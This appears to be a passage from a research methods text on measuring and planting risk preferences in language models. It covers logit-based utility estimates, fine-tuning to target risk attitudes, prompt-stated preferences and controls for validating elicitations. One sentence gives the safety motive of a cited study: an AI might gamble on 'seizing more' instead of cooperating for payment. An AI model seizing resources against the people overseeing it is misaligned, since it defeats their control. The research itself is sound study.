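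Before a model produces a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. At the usual setting, the probability of a token is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the odds of one token over another depend only on the difference between their logits. The multinomial logit model that Reusens and colleagues fitted to hotel choices has the same form, with utilities in place of logits. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the logits as utilities. They read them directly from seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and estimated them from repeated choices for five proprietary models.

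This equivalence is exact, but it holds for any question with labeled answers. A model's logits on a chemistry exam would be utilities in the same sense, so the equivalence doesn't show that a model wants what it picks.

To summarize each model's risk attitude, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Suppose portfolio A has a return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and portfolio B has a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 30. Then A is worth 6 − 136β and B is worth 12 − 1,044β, so B is better when β is below about 0.0066.

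All twelve models were risk averse, with estimates of β from 0.0031 to 0.0114, so some would take A in this example and others B. Every model also favored a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, and few of their rankings contained cycles.

The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. When two portfolios are identical, a model should give each label the same probability. On an index where 1 means equal probabilities, only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored above 0.3, and several others scored close to 0. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both shouldn't change the odds between the first two, but the models scored from 0.12 to 0.92 on a similar index.

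Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders to remove the effect of position from their estimates. Among the open-weight models, position never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both counts, but it determined 42 percent of choices when the two portfolios were about equally good. A switching point lies where two options are about equally good, so listing order can distort it even when order shows no effect in easy choices.

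The estimates also depended on the wording, and in some models the differences were large. The table shows β for the four models that Buchanan and Foster also tested with reasoning.

| Model | Standard prompt | Compact table | Neutral synonyms | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
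| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

Next, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning they trained the finished model further. For each pair of portfolios, they computed the logit gap that a chosen β implied and trained the model to bring its own gap closer to it. They also penalized the model for favoring a label and for changing its odds when a worse option appeared. They made one version with a target β of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and another with 0.0045.

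On pairs not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560, or 13 percent below and 1.3 percent above their targets. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their printed standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) from its estimate. The misses are still small for most practical purposes. Both versions also treated identical portfolios almost equally. Compared with its effect on the original model, the irrelevant third option affected the near-neutral version slightly less and the more risk-averse version more.

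This is good evidence that training can set a risk attitude precisely and that the estimator can recover it. It is weaker evidence about whether an elicitation can separate a preference from a textbook answer, which the experiment was not designed to test. The test pairs had the same format as the training pairs, and the checks with other wordings covered only the unmodified models.

The choice of targets also limits what the results can show. A β of 0.0001 leads to nearly the same choices as maximizing expected return, so a model that calculated expected returns would pass that test. The other target, 0.0045, is almost exactly half the original model's 0.0091. An elicitation that pulled the original model halfway towards maximizing expected return would give about the same estimate without any planted preference. A target above 0.0091 would avoid this, because the same pull would move the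 estimate away from the target.

### Stating the preference in the prompt

Researchers can also plant a preference by describing it in the prompt, which is quicker but gives them less control. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 by default, 44.6 after a prompt that encouraged risk and 15.9 after one that encouraged caution. The prompts moved the score in the intended direction but didn't set it to a particular value. Wang, Li and Chen also trained models on choices generated from a specified utility function, and found this more stable than prompting or giving examples in the prompt.

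A model may not act on a preference even when it is told exactly what that preference is. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same four medical conditions and four models as in their study of belief reports. From each model's probabilities and decisions, they estimated the relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions. Then they told the model which penalties to use and estimated them again.

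The results only partly support Sun and colleagues' description of models as reverting to their own trade-offs. The estimated cost ratios usually moved in the requested direction, but some stopped short of the target, some landed near it and some went past it. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 had the highest rate. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, which is the opposite of reverting. A model that stops short may still be using its own trade-offs, or it may have trouble applying a table of costs.

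It is also unclear what the models would revert to. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the decision prompt, even one the model had given in another conversation, the models became more willing to make a diagnosis and their implied costs changed considerably. So the preferences estimated without stated costs depended partly on how the prompt presented the uncertainty.

Asking a model what its preferences are is a poor way to check whether a stated preference affects its decisions. In a study by Yamin and colleagues, the costs that models reported for the task in general accounted for 24 to 58 percent of the models' decisions. Costs inferred from the decisions accounted for 61 to 82 percent, though they had an advantage because they were fitted to those same decisions.

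A better check is to measure how the model's choices have changed. When Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model would adopt the stated costs, the benefit they predicted had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual benefit. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs implied by the model's new decisions. Similarly, if a model prompted with square-root utility reports 37 for the gamble worth 25, the elicitation may have pulled the answer towards 50, or the model may never have fully adopted the preference. The experimenter needs to check separately whether it did before she blames the elicitation.

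A stated utility function also has the drawback of working like an induced value, because the model can calculate 25 from the formula in the prompt as an exercise. When the preference is trained into the model, the prompt doesn't state it, so the trial looks more like an experiment on a home-grown value.

### Formats that the training did not include

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, planted a preference both ways and tested it in unfamiliar formats. They were interested in safety, because an AI system that dislikes risk might accept a modest payment for cooperating when it could gamble on seizing more. They chose the utility function

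u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is in dollars. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of −0.684, so its certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a character with this attitude and tried them on four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. One method put the description in the prompt. The other trained a model to answer without the description as a copy with the description would. The training prompts were open-ended situations, such as planning a research budget. The main test used menus of two options with stated probabilities, a format left out of the training prompts and therefore new to the models. For comparison, they trained other copies directly on low-stakes menus.

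All four models followed the description when it was in the prompt. Training reproduced this behavior well in the two Gemma models but much less fully in the two Qwen models, so researchers can't assume that the same training plants an equally strong preference in every model.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format again by hiding the decision inside a larger task, having the model act through a software tool, replacing probabilities with words like "likely", or letting the model divide a budget freely. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models followed the planted utility function in 90 and 95 percent of cases on average, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the menu-trained copies. On the Gemma models, the menu-trained copies did as well as the character-trained versions or better.

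When there was no menu to choose from, the menu-trained copies often answered in the pattern they had learned in training and put the whole budget on the gamble. A researcher who had tested them only on menus would have thought they were risk averse.

The character-trained version of the largest Gemma model had a different problem. On gambles close to the point of indifference, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. It had learned to avoid risk, but not to the intended degree. If an elicitation returned $20 for this model's coin flip, that value might be an accurate measure of its disposition, even though researchers had aimed for $38.

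### Controls for a planted-preference trial

The first control is an unmodified copy of the model, given every version of the task. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all their models, so an unmodified model might already switch at 28. Suppose the unmodified copy reports 47 in the transparent version and 46 in the disguised one, while the trained copy reports 45 and 28. In that case, training lowered the disguised answer by 18 and the transparent answer by only 2. If the unmodified copy had also switched at 29, the share of 0.12 would mostly reflect the model's usual behavior.

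Training can change more than the planted preference. Dhoot and colleagues found that their training made all four models more likely to choose immediate rewards. It helps to train a second copy of the model on the same situations, but with answers that maximize expected value. Differences between the two copies are then more likely to come from the planted preference. The experimenter should also check that the copy with the planted preference can still recognize BDM and compute the gamble's expected value. If it has lost either ability, it is unlikely to give the textbook answer, and the elicitation will look better than it is.

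The experimenter also needs to plant preferences of several strengths, because testing only one can't show what kind of error an elicitation makes. If utility is money raised to the power r, an even chance of 100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of 100 × (1/2)^(1/r). The table compares an elicitation that moves every answer 80 percent of the way to 50 with one that adds 20 to every answer.

| Planted utility of x | Certainty equivalent | Report if pulled 80% of the way to 50 | Report if 20 too high |
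|---|---|---|---|
| Cube root of x | 12.5 | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Square root of x | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| x to the power 2/3 | 35.4 | 47.1 | 55.4 |
| x squared | 70.7 | 54.1 | 90.7 |

With square-root utility alone, the two errors look the same. The last row, a preference for risk, separates them best because a pull towards the textbook answer lowers the report, while a constant error raises it.

The shares become less precise as the planted value gets closer to 50. If reports have a standard deviation of 10 across 40 independent wordings, the standard error of the share for square-root utility is 10/(25 × √40), or about 0.06. For the third row, where the planted value is 14.6 away from 50, it is about 0.11.

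The training format should differ from both versions of the elicitation. A common way to plant square-root utility is to train a model on choices between a sure amount and a gamble, but a disguised price list consists of the same kind of choices. The model might then do well on the disguised version because it resembles the training data, even if hiding the mechanism made no difference. When Sun and colleagues trained models to report beliefs and act on them, the gains similarly depended on using the same format for training and testing. The experimenter can instead train on open-ended advice and check the preference in a third format, such as dividing a budget, before running either elicitation. If that check shows that the model values the gamble at 30, she should measure the shares from 30.

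Finally, she should compare preferences planted by training with preferences stated in the prompt. Suppose that in the transparent version a model told to use square-root utility reports 25, but a copy trained to have the same preference reports 45. The first result would show that the model can work out the right price from a utility function. The second would suggest that the description of BDM leads the trained copy to give a textbook answer instead of one based on its trained preference.

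### Is a planted preference only another learned answer?

A skeptic could say that this method replaces one learned answer with another. In this view, researchers train a model to output 25 instead of 50, it outputs 25, and they conclude they have measured a preference.

The objection holds for a model that has only learned how to respond to a certain kind of question, as the menu-trained copies apparently had. It is weaker when the preference also guides the model's choices in new gambles and formats. A model that values an 80 percent chance of 50 at 32, splits a budget accordingly and makes the matching choice through a software tool has learned something more general than how to answer one kind of question. All of a language model's dispositions come from training in some way, including any we would want to call its own, so a preference isn't disqualified just because researchers planted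 it.

The trial also doesn't require the planted disposition to count as a preference. It tests the elicitation, much as a technician tests a scale with a known weight, so the model only needs a stable disposition that differs from the textbook answer and that the experimenter has checked in another way. If the transparent version returns 45 for such a model, it fails the test.

But a successful trial can't show that the model wants money. Zhou and Ackerman's models did no better work for outcomes they preferred, and a planted risk attitude might likewise fail to motivate a model. To find out, an experimenter would have to test whether the model gives anything up to get the option its risk attitude favors.

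### From planted to natural preferences

A failed trial is more informative than a successful one. If a design can't recover a strong, well-defined preference that the experimenter has confirmed by other means, she has little reason to trust it on a weaker preference she knows nothing about. Success doesn't show that the design will work on natural preferences, which are harder to recover.

Planted preferences can be much stronger than natural ones. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates, a one-point rise in a portfolio's value moved the unmodified Llama's logit gap by 0.039. After fine-tuning, it moved the gap by 1.00 in the near-neutral version and 0.72 in the other, so the trained models responded to value about 18 to 26 times as strongly. Small effects of wording or position that would barely change the trained models' choices could determine the original model's. Researchers should therefore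 also plant weak preferences, with choice probabilities close to those of the unmodified model, to find the weakest preference the design can detect.

Natural preferences may also lack a neat mathematical form. Buchanan and Foster used the formula for V to fine-tune their models, so it accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the models' logit gaps. Wang, Li and Chen tried many utility functions on unmodified models' choices between two lotteries. The best one predicted 94 percent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices but only 60 percent of those made by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. Guessing would get about half right. A design that recovers square-root utility could return a precise-looking certainty equivalent for a model like the reasoning model, although no single number describes its choices.

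The experimenter can include a model trained to be indifferent, which picks each option half the time whatever the amounts. The design should yield no stable value for this model. If it yields a value of 40 for the gamble, a similar value from an ordinary model is no evidence of a preference.

The planted preferences should also concern the same subject matter as the natural ones the design is meant to measure. The best evidence of natural preferences in models concerns the tasks they do, such as the aversion to tedious work that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found, rather than money they can't spend. Recovering planted preferences over money is weak evidence that a design can measure that aversion. For the catalogue task, researchers could train one model to treat sorting 40 words as equivalent to proofreading three entries, and another to treat it as equivalent to proofreading nine. The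 theory doesn't predict a number here, so the competing answer is the one the unmodified model gives. If that answer is 6, a good design should return values near 3 and 9 for the trained copies, and a design that returns about 6 for all three models is measuring a shared guess about how tedious the jobs are.
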